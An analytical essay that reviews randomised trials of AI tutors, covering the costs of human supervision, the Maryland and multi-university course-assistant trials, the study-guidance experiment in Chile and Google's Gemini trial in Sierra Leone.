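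Tutor CoPilot makes a human tutor better, but the school still has to pay for one.

### Cost, delay and habit

The fourth premise is the weakest. After the 2025 trial, the researchers ran a small simulation in which six tutors handled conversations with six colleagues who played pupils. New conversations kept arriving until the tutors couldn't keep up. Working alone, tutors managed an average of 2.3 conversations at once, and each lasted 3.9 minutes. When they supervised LearnLM, they managed 3.5 at once, lasting 5.1 minutes each. The number they could complete in an hour is:

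conversations at once × 60 ÷ minutes per conversation

Tutors working alone could handle an estimated 35 or so conversations an hour, and tutors supervising an AI about 41. At a typical British online tutor's rate of £35.29 an hour, supervision reduced the cost of a conversation by 14 percent, from £1.00 to £0.86.

Using the model cost less than a penny per conversation, so nearly all the cost of supervised AI tutoring is the supervisor. A school that pays for one gets little of the price advantage that makes AI tutors attractive. School districts that use the supervised LearnLM service still pay for human labour through their subscription, which has to cover the tutors' pay, although FutureEd says that districts avoid this cost because the subscription includes the tutors.

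Checking also takes time. The AI can draft a reply in seconds, but the pupil has to wait for a human tutor who is handling two or three other conversations to read it. Supervised conversations were 31 percent longer in the simulation, though this may be partly because LearnLM asked more questions.

A supervisor who handled 41 conversations an hour, with eight drafts in each, would check about 330 drafts an hour, or one every 11 seconds. In that time she would have to read the pupil's message and the draft, decide whether the draft was right and, in about a quarter of cases, rewrite it. At the error rate found in the trial, she would see a factual error about once every two hours.

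People who monitor a machine that is nearly always right tend to stop looking closely, which psychologists call automation bias. The trial's supervisors changed a quarter of the drafts, so they did not approve everything, but a change such as deleting an emoji doesn't show that the supervisor checked the algebra. They were also experienced teachers in a seven-week study that recorded every decision, and busy staff in their second year of the job might be less careful. One tutor said that by the end she was disappointed when she got a session without the AI's suggestions.

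Supervisors may approve a draft because it is good or because they checked it carelessly, and the approval rate doesn't show which. Researchers could test the checking by inserting deliberately wrong drafts, counting how many the supervisors approved, and correcting those before any pupil saw them. The trial included no such test, so nobody knows how many errors live checking would catch.

### Cheaper forms of supervision

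Eedi plans to stop checking every message. In its next design, the AI would work alone, and a human tutor would step in when the software flagged a conversation that was going wrong. Schools can also review conversations afterwards, filter messages automatically, or control the material the AI uses to answer.

Suppose an AI tutor wrongly tells a pupil that 3x − 2 = 12 is correct. A live supervisor could stop the message before she read it. Someone who reviewed the log that evening would be too late to prevent the confusion, but could tell her teacher and correct the tutor's prompt, which would protect later pupils. Reviewing logs takes little time because a reviewer can read a sample, but a sample reliably reveals only common faults. If one message in 1,000 contained a serious error, a reviewer who read 100 random messages would have about a 10 percent chance of seeing one, and would need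 to read about 3,000 to have a 95 percent chance.

An automatic filter can check every message without delay or fatigue. Most filters look for harmful content, so they would miss this algebra mistake, though a second model could compare the reply with the correct solution. Filters also raise false alarms. Suppose one message in 10,000 is harmful, and a filter catches 95 percent of harmful messages but wrongly flags 1 percent of harmless ones. In a million messages, it would flag 95 harmful ones and about 10,000 harmless ones. Fewer than one alarm in a hundred would be real, so the person receiving them might soon start dismissing them by habit.

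Teachers can also choose the tutor's material in advance, for instance by giving it the correct solution. This makes some errors less likely but can't correct those that still occur.

These methods catch different problems, and a school could combine several of them for much less than live checking costs. For school mathematics with the correct answer in the prompt, the evidence doesn't justify paying a teacher to approve every message indefinitely. Live checking is easier to justify for young children and in the first weeks of a new product, when supervisors would find faults that the developer could fix. It is also easier to justify in subjects such as history, which involve interpretation and may offer no single correct answer to compare the tutor's replies with. These conclusions are judgements, because nobody has compared pupils who had live supervision with similar pupils who had only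 the cheaper safeguards.

### What official rules require

The Department for Education's *Generative AI*, updated in January 2026, sets out product safety standards that suppliers of AI for schools in England are expected to follow. The standards are guidance, written mainly for developers. They matter more now because, as Computer Weekly's *Six companies selected as AI tutoring development partners* (2026) reports, the government has chosen six companies to help develop AI tutoring tools for schools.

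Under the standards on filtering and monitoring, software monitors each conversation and people respond. A product for pupils should block harmful content throughout a conversation, record what the pupil and the AI write, and alert staff if a pupil looks for harmful material or reveals a possible safeguarding problem. The standards don't require a person to approve each message. Reports to staff should also be clear to non-experts and not too burdensome, which may help with false alarms.

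Other standards concern teaching. A product should start with hints or partial steps, and show a full solution only after the pupil has made a genuine attempt. It should also report to teachers how often pupils ask it to do their thinking for them. Under the standards, developers should avoid names, avatars and phrases such as "I think" that make a program seem like a person, except in short role-play exercises such as language practice. LearnLM's human name in the 2025 trial and the cartoon teachers in Goblins would not meet this standard.

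The European Union's AI Act applies its strictest duties to systems it classes as high-risk. As passed in 2024, the Act counts any AI that evaluates learning outcomes as high-risk, including when the results steer a student's learning. A tutor that estimates what pupils know and chooses their next problems could well be covered, while a chatbot that only answers questions might not be. Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026) confirms that not every AI system used in education is high-risk.

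The Act requires that people be able to oversee high-risk systems effectively, and it specifically warns about automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a system's output. It doesn't require a person to approve every message. An amendment that took effect in July 2026 postponed the high-risk duties for education from August 2026 to 2 December 2027.

The delay doesn't cover providers' duty to make sure people know they are dealing with an AI when this isn't obvious. AKOS's *Digital omnibus on artificial intelligence*, a summary from the Slovenian regulator, lists providers of systems that interact directly with people among those whose transparency duties were not postponed. According to COBALT's *Digital Omnibus on AI*, these duties have applied since 2 August 2026. An unsupervised tutor in the EU could not lawfully follow the trial's instruction to hide that it was a bot. The rule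 is harder to apply to a supervised tutor, because a teacher has read and approved everything the pupil sees.

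## Do AI tutors work better when teachers supply the material and the instructions?

Teachers can influence an AI tutor's replies before any student opens it. This takes far less labour than checking each message, because the teacher does the work once and it affects every conversation. Some teachers supply course files, such as lecture notes, past exams and worked solutions. Some write the tutor's instructions. Others show students how to study with the tutor.

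Two large university trials published in autumn 2026 seem to have conflicting results on whether this preparation helps. At the University of Maryland, students whose instructors had connected a chatbot to their course files got lower grades than students without the chatbot. The other trial covered 19 other universities, where students did better in exams if their instructors had designed their own AI tools.

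### The case for curation

Accuracy is the most obvious reason to give a tutor course files. A strong model seldom needs help with standard topics, but it may need help with the course's own conventions. Econometrics textbooks, for instance, use SSE in two opposite ways. In some it means the explained sum of squares, which is the variation in the data that a model accounts for. In others it means the sum of squared errors, which is the variation the model leaves unexplained. If SST is the total variation, the share explained is SSE ÷ SST in the first kind of book and 1 − SSE ÷ SST in the second. If the total is 100 and the model explains 80, a student who takes SSE from the first kind of book and the formula from the second gets 0.2 instead of 0.8. A general chatbot can explain both conventions but has no way to determine which one the exam will use, whereas a tutor with the lecture notes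 can look it up.

Instructions let the teacher decide how much help students get with each task. A software company doesn't know which exercises count towards the grade or what the class will cover next week. In Li and colleagues' 19-university trial, one tool for a Python lab explained errors but didn't write code that students could submit for marks. Another was a short pre-class quiz in which students had to explain each answer before moving on. Instructors could also read the chat logs, and some used them to find out where students were getting stuck.

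Students and staff often like such tools. In interviews about a course assistant at the University of South Florida, Topsakal, Wang and Small (2026) found that its main strength was its close fit with the course materials. In the survey by Li and colleagues, 23 percent of the students who explained what they liked mentioned content tailored to their course, and one thought the tool was often more accurate than ChatGPT. But connecting the course files doesn't guarantee a close fit or accurate replies. In the same survey, 20 percent of the students who described what they disliked or wanted changed asked for a closer match with the course, and 11 percent asked for more accurate replies.

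Giving an AI tutor the course files can improve its answers, but it doesn't ensure that students ask useful questions or try a problem before asking for help. *AI Tutors in Higher Education* notes that many people expect tutors based on validated content to transform universities, although experimental evidence is scarce. Maryland's trial was one of the first large tests of that expectation.

### The Maryland trial

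The University of Maryland built a chatbot called the Virtual Study Assistant. Before offering it to all 40,000 students, the provost asked Jing Liu, who also led the Goblins study, to test it, according to Barshay. The provost co-wrote the paper, so the university published an unfavourable result about its own product.

The assistant ran on GPT-4o and used retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) to answer from files each instructor had selected. Instructors could also choose whether it answered questions directly, which was the default, or guided students towards an answer.

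The instructors were volunteers. The University of Maryland's recruitment notice, *AI Pilot Research Study*, invited people who taught one section of a multi-section course and required at least two instructors from a course to agree. The researchers then randomly assigned instructors within groups that taught the same or similar courses. In autumn 2025, 15 of the 30 instructors added the assistant to their course websites and the other 15 taught without it.

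*The Effects of Access to a Course-Integrated AI Tutor on Student Performance*, by Liu, Sweet and colleagues, covers 2,379 students. Among sections of the same course, final grades were 0.37 SD lower where students had the AI tutor. Across all the courses, they were 0.29 SD lower, but this difference was not statistically significant by the usual standard. Homework scores did not improve either. The October working paper, *The Effects of Course-Integrated AI Tutoring on Student Performance and Engagement*, gives the same main results.

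Students with the assistant also seemed to do less on the course website. In sections of the same course, they viewed fewer pages (−0.37 SD) and were active on fewer days (−0.51 SD) than students without it. Their recorded participation, which covers discussion posts, submitted assignments and quizzes, was 0.90 SD lower. Estimated grade losses were more than twice as large among students who were the first in their family to attend college as among other students.

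### Could so few users explain the loss?

Only about 15 percent of the students who had the assistant ever used it. If the assistant affected nobody else, the effect on each user must have been:

−0.37 ÷ 0.15 ≈ −2.5 SD

The website of the Center for Educational Data Science and Innovation, which Liu directs, gives the average loss as about four percentage points. Each user would therefore have lost about 27 points, enough to turn an A into a D. A loss that large isn't credible, especially since about 40 percent of users opened the assistant for only one session. The same calculation for participation gives a loss of 6 standard deviations per user.

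The 15 percent is an average over all the courses, and use may have been higher in the sections behind the 0.37 SD figure. But even if half the students in those sections had used the assistant, each user would have had to lose about 0.74 SD on average to produce that figure. By comparison, the plain chatbot in the Turkish experiment lowered exam marks by about 0.2 SD, even though students used it to get through most of their practice.

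Bartanen (2026), an education professor who describes himself as "AI-forward", focuses his critique on low use in *AI tutoring lowers student performance and engagement. Or does it?* He points out that most courses had almost no use, and that one or two science and technology courses accounted for most of it. With so few users, he would expect an effect close to zero, so he thinks readers could reasonably dismiss the findings for that reason alone. He also objects to the word "tutoring", because only two instructors were using tutor mode at the end of the term.

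The students' requests support his second objection. About 74 percent asked for information, explanations or solutions, 11 percent for practice or test preparation, and 0.7 percent for feedback on the student's own work. *Students Got an AI Tutor Built for Their Class* (L O L G O P, 2026), a blog post hostile to AI in schools, reports 3,460 requests in total, so only about 24 in the whole term asked for feedback. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that their results apply to the assistant as instructors set it up and not to AI tutoring with more guidance.

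Bartanen is right that use of the assistant can't explain a loss this large. But a randomised trial can reveal effects that nobody expected, so low use doesn't prove the loss was due to chance. If the loss is real, most of it occurred among students who never opened the assistant.

### Three explanations for the loss

Liu and colleagues point to the wider spread of AI at the university and in society. According to L O L G O P, the idea is that an official assistant made AI seem more expected or acceptable in the course. This changed how students worked, even if they didn't use the assistant. For example, they might have felt freer to give their homework to ChatGPT.

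If many students had done so, their homework marks should have risen, as they did in China, where exam marks fell at the same time. At Maryland, the effect on homework marks was zero or negative. Students in the comparison sections could also use ChatGPT whenever they liked, so this explanation requires a slight change in what seemed acceptable to have had a very large effect on behaviour. It is possible but has little direct support.

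The assistant could also have changed what instructors did. Instructors who expected it to answer routine questions may have posted fewer reminders or held fewer discussions, which would have affected everyone in the class. But on its *Fall 2025 AI Research Study* page, the University of Maryland told instructors to treat the assistant as a supplement to office hours and students' own work, not a replacement. In a survey, users were more likely than non-users in the same classes to report asking their instructors fewer questions, but there were too few users for this to explain the loss.

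The remaining explanation is that the two groups of instructors differed by chance. The trial had thousands of students but only 30 instructors, and an instructor's habits affect the whole class. Some instructors set a quiz every week and others set two exams a term, so recorded participation can differ greatly between sections for reasons unrelated to AI. Some also grade more strictly.

If the average grade varied between instructors of the same course with an SD of 5 percentage points, the averages of two randomly chosen groups of eight instructors would differ by at least 4 points about one time in nine, even if neither group had an AI tutor. Statistical tests are meant to allow for this variation, but they become unreliable with so few instructors, as the StudentBench comparison did with so few human tutors. One unusual set of instructors could have produced the falls in grades, page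 views and participation, so these falls don't confirm one another.

A notice for an EDUCAUSE conference session, *AI, AI Everywhere, and Not a Chance to Think*, describes the study as having over 40 instructors and 3,000 students, more than the paper reports. If the people missing from the paper dropped out after learning their group assignment, the remaining groups may have been less alike than random assignment would have made them.

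Chance differences between instructors seem at least as likely an explanation as a change in students' attitudes to AI. The trial gives universities good reason to doubt that adding a chatbot to every course website will raise grades. It is much weaker evidence on whether course files make a tutor better for the students who use it. If the assistant had raised each user's grade by 0.3 SD, the average gain would have been 0.3 × 0.15, or 0.045 SD, too small for a trial with 30 instructors to detect.

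### Instructors who designed their own tools

Li and colleagues required each instructor, before randomisation, to submit a written proposal for using AI in a particular course and explain why it should help. Instructors could propose building a homework assistant around an assignment and the course materials, but not just letting students use ChatGPT for the assignment. The trial covered 7,200 enrolments in 55 classes between spring 2025 and spring 2026, in applied science, technology and mathematics courses such as statistics, machine learning and forecasting.

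The trial used a delayed-start design. The researchers grouped classes by subject and level, mostly in groups of two or three, and randomly chose which would introduce their AI tools immediately and which would wait a term. Every instructor who waited introduced the tools the next time they taught the course.

Both groups had volunteered and received the same technical help and training, so keener instructors in one group are unlikely to explain the difference. The researchers also compared each class with earlier classes taught by the same instructor. As in the Chinese study, they estimated the effect from how much more one group had changed than the other. An instructor who always marks strictly does so in both periods, so strictness doesn't affect the estimate.

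The researchers counted only proctored, in-person exams that students took without AI. The tools raised scores by 0.32 SD based on individual students' results (95 percent interval 0.06 to 0.59) and by 0.26 SD based on class averages (0.02 to 0.51). The benefit could plausibly be very small or more than half a standard deviation.

The researchers detected no change in student satisfaction or in engagement, which they measured using indicators such as attendance, completed homework and time on the course website. The AI tool may still have worked by getting students to practise more, because they could have practised with it without any of these measures recording it.

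### How much does the 19-university result prove?

The estimate is based on many students but relatively few classes. Over three terms, only 21 newly randomised classes had to wait while 29 started immediately, and the researchers excluded some of these classes from the analysis. The classes that waited adopted their tools a term later, so the study can't compare students who used the tools for years with students who never had them.

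The analysis of exam scores included 44 of the trial's 67 class-terms (a class-term is one class in one term). The researchers dropped ten because students might have used AI in the exam. That rule is sensible, but they had not planned it in advance. They dropped most of the other 13 because the instructor, curriculum or exam had changed.

The analysis also left out two class-terms in which the instructors had not properly introduced their tools. One instructor had found the tool's replies too inaccurate and lacked the time to improve them. Other instructors would have the same problem, so excluding this class could make the approach look more reliable than it is. A second analysis that included both class-terms gave similar results.

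Many of the people who built the tools also helped write the paper, which credits nearly forty of its authors with recruiting participants, designing AI tools and preparing student data. Two of its authors, Hamsa Bastani and Alp Sungu, had worked on the Turkish experiment that found harm. Instructors had to choose their exam measure before they learned which group they were in, so they could not pick the most flattering one later. But they knew which classes had the tools, and many presumably wrote or marked the exams themselves. An instructor who hopes a tool will work might unintentionally set questions that resemble its exercises.

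Several tools were designed for exam preparation. One turned concepts from earlier tests into new practice questions, and another gave the answers to a practice exam one at a time and explained each. Among students who explained what they liked, 49 percent mentioned practice or exam preparation. Studying with an instructor's own practice questions is a good way to revise, but it may raise exam scores more than general understanding, as it did with the narrow tests in Bloom's experiments.

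The tools also varied a great deal. Li and colleagues counted 33 types, and a class typically used them for three purposes. They analysed the tools of 30 classes, and the table shows how many of these classes used AI for each purpose.

| Purpose | Classes |
|---|---|
| Explaining course content and answering questions about deadlines or rules | 25 |
| Coaching students with questions | 19 |
| Practice, exam preparation and feedback | 18 |
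| Role-play with simulated clients or executives | 8 |
| Interactive simulations and games | 8 |
| Reflection and links to students' careers | 6 |
| Learning to check and improve AI output | 5 |

A course assistant that explains lecture notes is fairly similar to what Maryland had, but a simulated executive who challenges students' recommendations is a new classroom exercise. The trial was too small to show which of these helped. It also had no comparison group of instructors who put the same effort into redesigning their courses without AI. Some of the gain may therefore come from better exercises that an instructor could have run without AI, although one person can't play a different client for each of a hundred students.

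Both groups volunteered, so volunteering doesn't make the comparison unfair, but it does limit who the result applies to. These instructors wanted to use AI, had ideas for it, and could draw on workshops, sample instructions and a platform that the researchers had developed with Google. Even so, one said they had rewritten the prompt several times but it "kept giving out details". A university that simply told all its staff to design an AI tutor might get much weaker results.

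### Do the two trials contradict each other?

Li and colleagues oversimplify when they attribute their better result to letting instructors design the tools and cite the Maryland trial as evidence against tools that universities impose. Maryland's instructors also volunteered, selected the files and could change the assistant's mode, but nearly all left it in the default mode, which answered questions directly.

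Several other differences between the trials could each explain part of the gap. The Maryland trial measured final grades, which can include homework and participation, while Li and colleagues measured only exams. The Maryland trial also included humanities courses, unlike the 19-university trial. Li and colleagues had each instructor's earlier results as a baseline, which matters a good deal with so few instructors.

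Still, the two results are compatible. At Maryland, instructors supplied material for an optional chatbot, and 85 percent of students ignored it. In the other trial, many instructors gave students specific activities, such as a role-play, a quiz before class or a set of practice questions. Use was uneven there too. One instructor said some students used the tool a lot "while the rest used it once". Planned activities plausibly worked better than an optional source of answers, but neither trial tested this directly.

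### Guidance for students in Chile

A smaller trial in Chile isolated one of these elements. In *Guidance Over Adoption*, Gallegos (2026) describes an assistant he built inside ChatGPT for an econometrics course at Universidad Adolfo Ibáñez, a selective university. He gave it notes, problem sets, exams and solutions from ten previous semesters. About 300 students in seven coordinated sections took part in two experiments during one semester, and all of them could use the assistant throughout.

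Before the midterm exam, Gallegos randomly chose a third of the students to receive three messages promoting the assistant. The messages included a link, an example of how to use it to prepare for the exam, and a short video. The share of students who knew about the assistant rose by 21 percentage points, and the share who reported using it rose by 11 points. Midterm scores did not detectably improve.

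The promotion persuaded so few students to use the assistant that the experiment couldn't show whether using it helped them. If each of these additional users had gained 0.3 SD, the average gain would have been 0.3 × 0.11, or about 0.03 SD. Chance alone commonly produces differences of about 0.12 SD in a simple comparison of groups this size.

Before the final exam, Gallegos drew a new random sample of about half the students and sent them three emails about how to study with the assistant. The emails recommended working through problems step by step, included prompts to copy for getting practice questions and feedback, and encouraged students to check the answers.

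Students who were sent this guidance scored 0.21 SD higher on the final exam and were 12 percentage points more likely to pass it. The gain came from questions that required written reasoning; there was no detectable effect on multiple-choice questions. Both groups could use the same assistant with the same files, so neither the tool nor its material can explain the difference.

But this result has the same problem as Maryland's. The guidance increased the share of students who reported using the assistant as a tutor by only 10 percentage points. If those students accounted for the whole gain, they would have improved by about 2.1 SD on average, which is no more believable than a loss of 2.5 SD. Some of the gain may have come from students who already used the assistant as a tutor and started using it better, or from students who copied the prompts into a different chatbot. The emails may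 also have reminded students to practise, although the earlier promotional messages did not raise midterm scores.

Chance may also have inflated the estimate. With 289 students in the second experiment, a simple comparison has a margin of error of about 0.23 SD, though adjusting for students' backgrounds may narrow it. But some students passed the advice on to friends in the comparison group, which would make the measured effect too small. Students reported their use of the assistant in a short survey just before each exam, because it did not track individual users.

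Sending three emails costs almost nothing, so even a gain much smaller than 0.21 SD would be worth having. Other universities could easily repeat the experiment, and should before relying on the exact figure. *Bridging GenAI policy and practice* (2026), a randomised trial in an introductory programming course, found that brief instruction led students to write prompts better suited to learning. That supports the first step in Gallegos's explanation, that students can learn to use the same tool differently, but better prompts don't necessarily lead to better exam results.

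### Smaller studies of course assistants

*A Randomized Controlled Trial of GenAI Tutors on Student Learning* compared students who had a RAG tutor with students who received conventional teaching in an introductory marketing course. It found no significant differences in performance, interest in the course or confidence. Students who used the tutor more did no better than those who used it less. Students who attended in person and those without jobs used it more, so the tutor, though available at any hour, did not mainly attract students who were short of time.

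At UMass Amherst, the economist Christian Rojas and two colleagues compared two sections of a course on antitrust economics. They encouraged the 29 students in one section to use general AI tools such as ChatGPT, gave them structured guidance and required them to disclose how they had used the tools. The 28 students in the other section could not use AI but received similar study support. The AI section was more engaged and confident, but its exam scores were no higher. With only 57 students, the study could easily have missed a gain as large as the one in Chile. Rojas and his colleagues also tested AI and guidance together, while Gallegos tested guidance among students who already had the AI.

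*AI Tutor and Student Outcomes*, a registered trial in introductory microeconomics, gives students a chatbot for some topics, such as supply or elasticity, and only the ordinary materials for others. Researchers can then compare each student's results across topics, as well as comparing students with each other, so differences in ability matter less. The registration doesn't include results. The trial compares having a chatbot with not having one, so it won't show whether the course-specific material makes the chatbot better.

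### Files, instructions or guidance?

The table shows what each of the main trials actually varied. It includes the Turkish experiment for comparison.

| Trial | Difference between the groups | What the comparison tests | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Turkish schools | Assistant with teachers' material and hints, or a plain chatbot | Material and instructions together | Exam marks about 0.2 SD higher |
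| Liu and colleagues | Assistant with course files, or no assistant | The offer of an assistant | Grades 0.37 SD lower in the same course |
| Li and colleagues | Instructors' own AI tools, or a term's wait for them | Material, instructions and new activities together | Exam scores 0.26 to 0.32 SD higher |
| Gallegos, midterm | Promotional messages, or none | Promotion | No detectable change |
| Gallegos, final exam | Study guidance, or none | Guidance to students | Exam scores 0.21 SD higher |

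Only the second Chilean experiment isolates the effect of one of the three things a teacher can supply, guidance to students. None of these trials compares a tutor that has course files with an otherwise identical one that doesn't. The Turkish experiment comes closest to testing instructions, but the hint-giving assistant also had the correct solutions, while the plain chatbot was right only about half the time. The assistant's advantage could therefore have come from the instructions or the solutions. The Harvard physics tutor also had worked solutions and detailed instructions, and its designers compared it with a class, not with a plain chatbot.

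A trial could separate the effect of course files from the effect of the teacher's instructions by giving every student in a course the same model and randomly assigning each student a version with the files, the instructions, both, or neither. It would need many students. It would also need a planned activity that required them to use the tutor, because low use would otherwise hide any difference, as it could have at Maryland.

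Until someone runs such a trial, the case for course files rests mostly on common sense. They are worth adding where a course has its own notation, methods or rules, and adding them takes little work if the notes already exist. But there is no good evidence that files alone improve learning, and an instructor who only uploads them may find, as most at Maryland did, that hardly anyone uses the tutor. The evidence for planned activities and study guidance is better, though it comes from volunteers in one trial and a single course in another. An instructor with a few hours to spare would probably do more good by designing an exercise around the tutor and showing students how to work through it than by adding more files.

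## What does the teacher contribute when a class learns with AI?

*Teaching with Gemini* (LearnLM Team and Fab AI, 2026) reports a trial in Sierra Leone. In 24 mathematics classes, teachers planned and led lessons in which pupils worked with an AI tutor. After eight weeks, these pupils had learned more than pupils in 24 ordinary classes. Google, which makes the tutor, ran the trial with Fab AI, an organisation that promotes technology for children who are learning the least.

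The trial took place in late 2025 in 12 government-supported junior secondary schools in Port Loko District. The 1,763 pupils were in grades 7 and 8 and at least 13 years old. The tutor was Guided Learning, a mode of Google's Gemini chatbot that mostly asks questions and gives hints. Google set up the accounts so that pupils could not switch to the ordinary chatbot.

### A lesson in four steps

Every mathematics teacher had a day of training before the researchers randomly chose which classes would use Gemini. The teachers learned to run a lesson like this:

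1. The teacher introduces the aim and checks what pupils already know.
2. Pupils work on the topic with Gemini in pairs, sharing a tablet or computer. One types while the other takes notes and helps to think, and they swap roles in the next lesson. The teacher walks around and helps pairs who are stuck.
3. The class discusses what the pairs have learned.
4. The teacher sums up the main points.

For each lesson, teachers had to set the aim, write an opening prompt for pupils to type, and draft the beginnings of questions to put on the blackboard. In a lesson on brackets, pupils might use the prompt to tell Gemini that they are in grade 8 in Sierra Leone and ask it to help them expand 3(x − 2). Teachers received no further coaching, but each school had a field monitor who charged the devices and dealt with technical problems.

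The researchers asked some classes to use Gemini in two of their four weekly mathematics periods, for 12 hours in all. The other classes had their usual lessons. Many, but not all, of the teachers taught both kinds of class.

### What the pupils gained

Google researchers led the study of a Google product, and Google.org, the company's charitable arm, helped pay for it. But the researchers registered their plan in advance and hired a consultancy, Oxford MeasurEd, to write and score the tests. The scorers did not know which pupils had used Gemini. Half the questions covered topics from the trial period, and the rest covered broader mathematics, including material from earlier grades.

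The intention-to-treat effect was 0.258 standard deviations (SD), with a 95 percent interval of 0.027 to 0.488. That would move a pupil from the 50th to the 60th percentile. The estimate adjusts for earlier scores, which makes the comparison fairer because the Gemini classes started about 0.17 SD behind. Without that adjustment, the effect was 0.216 SD and not statistically significant. With only 48 classes, the true effect could be very small or nearly half a standard deviation.

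Of the 871 pupils in the Gemini classes, 69 percent reached 12 hours. The researchers estimate the effect of doing so at 0.380 SD (0.040 to 0.719), roughly the effect of the offer divided by 0.69. This calculation attributes the whole gain to pupils who reached 12 hours, as if a pupil with 11 hours had learned nothing from Gemini. The researchers also estimated a gain of 0.016 SD per hour, which gives a much lower figure:

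12 hours × 0.016 SD = 0.19 SD

This assumes that every hour helps equally, which is more plausible than assuming that the hours before the twelfth have no effect. The 0.380 SD is therefore probably too high.

Pupils who began ahead gained more. The table gives the estimated effect for different groups, calculated from the published results.

| Pupils | Effect of being in a Gemini class |
|---|---|
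| 1 SD above average at the start | 0.45 SD |
| Average at the start | 0.25 SD |
| 1 SD below average at the start | 0.06 SD |
| Grade 8 | 0.35 SD |
| Grade 7 | −0.08 SD |

All of the average gain came from grade 8, while grade 7 pupils with Gemini did slightly worse than those without it. The trial had only 16 grade 7 classes, so the small loss may be due to chance, but there is no sign that they benefited. Both grades took the same tests, so the grade 8 gain may be another case of pupils who already know more gaining more.

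Many teachers thought weak reading held pupils back. Of the 16 to 20 who joined focus groups after the trial, 11 mentioned poor reading or writing, and three complained that Gemini's replies were too long. Yet pupils with better reading scores did not gain more from Gemini, possibly because pupils worked in pairs and a weak reader could rely on a partner. Nine teachers mentioned putting stronger and weaker pupils together.

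### More than a year of learning in eight weeks?

Ghahramani (2026), in *Measuring the impact of learning with AI in Sierra Leone and beyond*, Google's announcement of the results, equates the gain to 1.2 to 1.7 years of typical progress. These figures match the benchmark for low- and middle-income countries, 0.15 to 0.21 SD a year, that came up in the discussion of the Taipei trial:

0.258 ÷ 0.21 ≈ 1.2 years

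0.258 ÷ 0.15 ≈ 1.7 years

Dividing 0.380 SD the same way gives the 1.8 to 2.5 years that Ghahramani reports for 12 hours of use. The lower estimate of 0.19 SD gives 0.9 to 1.3 years.

The number of years is large mainly because pupils in many poorer countries learn little in a year of school, so even a moderate gain equals a lot of their usual progress. In this trial, the ordinary classes barely improved between the two tests (0.007 SD). The Gemini pupils improved much more, but they did not cover a year's curriculum in eight weeks.

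The conversion also hides how uncertain the estimate is. The 95 percent interval converts to a range from about seven weeks of learning to more than three years. As in Taipei, the benchmark fits the test poorly, because half the questions covered topics that pupils had just studied. No later test has shown how much of the gain lasted. It is safer to describe the gain as a move from the 50th to the 60th percentile.

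### Why so many pupils took part

Ghahramani contrasts the 69 percent of pupils in Sierra Leone who reached 12 hours with the five percent or so who typically use voluntary educational software as much as recommended, but the pupils in Sierra Leone were not volunteers. The researchers calculated hours of use mainly from attendance records, so the 69 percent shows that teachers held the lessons and pupils attended, not how many pupils would have chosen to use Gemini.

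Teachers still contribute by getting a class to use the tool. Oreopoulos and Low studied pupils in Tennessee who could choose whether to write to Khanmigo, and most seldom did. In Sierra Leone, the conversation with the AI was the assigned work, and the teacher supplied the opening message.

Pupils and Gemini exchanged 113,344 messages. Gemini asked guiding questions in 76 percent of its messages and gave direct solutions in 2 percent. The researchers used another Gemini model to sort the conversations, and it classed 97 percent of the exchange as on topic. Conversations in which pupils mainly wanted the solution fell from 25 percent of the exchange in the first week to 6 percent in the last. Pupils may have learned that asking for answers didn't work, or teachers may have become better at setting tasks.

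The number of messages also suggests that much of each lesson took place away from the keyboard. If pupils wrote half the messages and always worked in pairs, each pair sent about 130 over an average of 15 hours, or one every seven minutes. They presumably spent the rest of the time listening to the teacher, reading, typing slowly, talking to each other or waiting for help.

### What teachers did while pupils used Gemini

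In the focus groups, 14 teachers described moving around the room and helping pairs instead of lecturing. They corrected spelling, reworded questions and explained ideas that Gemini's replies had not made clear. One teacher recalled having to explain that Gemini's "Exactly!" was meant as congratulations, after pupils asked what it meant.

Teachers also had to keep the whole class on the same material. Gemini gave different pairs different examples, so when a teacher discussed one of them, other pupils objected that it wasn't on their screens. Gemini also sometimes changed the topic. One teacher found pupils reading about angles in a lesson on operations with whole numbers and told them to type the original topic again. A private tutor could go along with such a change, but pupils who are about to discuss their work as a class need to have studied the same topic.

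This was not always easier than ordinary teaching. Two teachers struggled to answer all the questions, and one described pupils calling for help "from all angles". Nine mentioned internet or power failures, which the field monitors often had to fix. Two said the Gemini lessons put them behind schedule. The teachers had a different job during these lessons, but the class still needed them throughout, so these findings don't support expecting the AI to free teachers for other work.

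### Was it the AI or the lesson?

The trial compared Gemini lessons with ordinary lessons, and the two differed in several ways besides the use of AI. Pupils in the Gemini classes worked in pairs, followed a four-step plan and discussed what they had done. They also had tablets or computers, which many found exciting. Their teachers prepared aims and questions for each lesson. Any of these differences could have raised scores even without an AI tutor.

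Better training can't explain the difference between the groups, because all the teachers had the same training. But the researchers told teachers of the ordinary classes to continue with standard lessons, so those pupils did not get the new structure.

Some Gemini classes may also have spent more time on mathematics than the ordinary classes. Four 45-minute periods a week come to 24 hours in eight weeks, and some classes recorded more than that with Gemini, so they must have used it in nearly every lesson and possibly in extra sessions. But a teacher of an ordinary class said he had organised additional lessons for his pupils, which would have made the measured effect smaller.

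A third group of classes could have separated the effect of the AI from the effect of the lesson structure. Teachers in this group would have used the same four steps, but the pairs would have worked from a printed sheet of questions, hints and worked solutions. Suppose these classes gained 0.15 SD over ordinary ones, while the Gemini classes gained 0.26. The structure would then account for 0.15 SD and Gemini for the other 0.11. If the classes with printed sheets also gained 0.26, a school could get the same benefit without buying tablets.

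Such a trial would have to be large. The comparison in Sierra Leone had a margin of error of about 0.23 SD, so another 24 classes would not have been enough to detect a difference of 0.11. By a rough calculation, each group would need about 200 classes for an 80 percent chance of detecting it. If the prewritten exercises were on tablets instead of printed sheets, the trial would also show whether the excitement came from the AI or the device.

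A fourth group of pupils could use Gemini during mathematics periods without the four-step lesson. Comparing them with pupils in the full Gemini lessons would show what the teacher's direction adds, which none of these trials has measured. *Teaching with Gemini* calls the teachers' contributions as essential as Gemini's. The study's design can't confirm this, but the low use of optional tutors elsewhere makes it plausible that pupils would have done less without a teacher's direction.

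Google and Fab AI are running more trials. One of them, *Rapid Evaluation of the Impact of Gemini Guided Learning* (Khawar, Roman Munoz and Valdes Aspillaga, 2026), was registered in August and covers science lessons in 16 schools in India. The plan was for 9,000 pupils in 240 classes, with Gemini used in about a third of science lessons for 13 weeks ending in September 2026. The same teachers take classes with and without Gemini, so differences between teachers should affect the results less than in Sierra Leone. The trial is large enough to have an 80 percent chance of detecting an effect of 0.144 SD. But it again has only two groups, so it will estimate the effect of the whole package more precisely without showing which part works.

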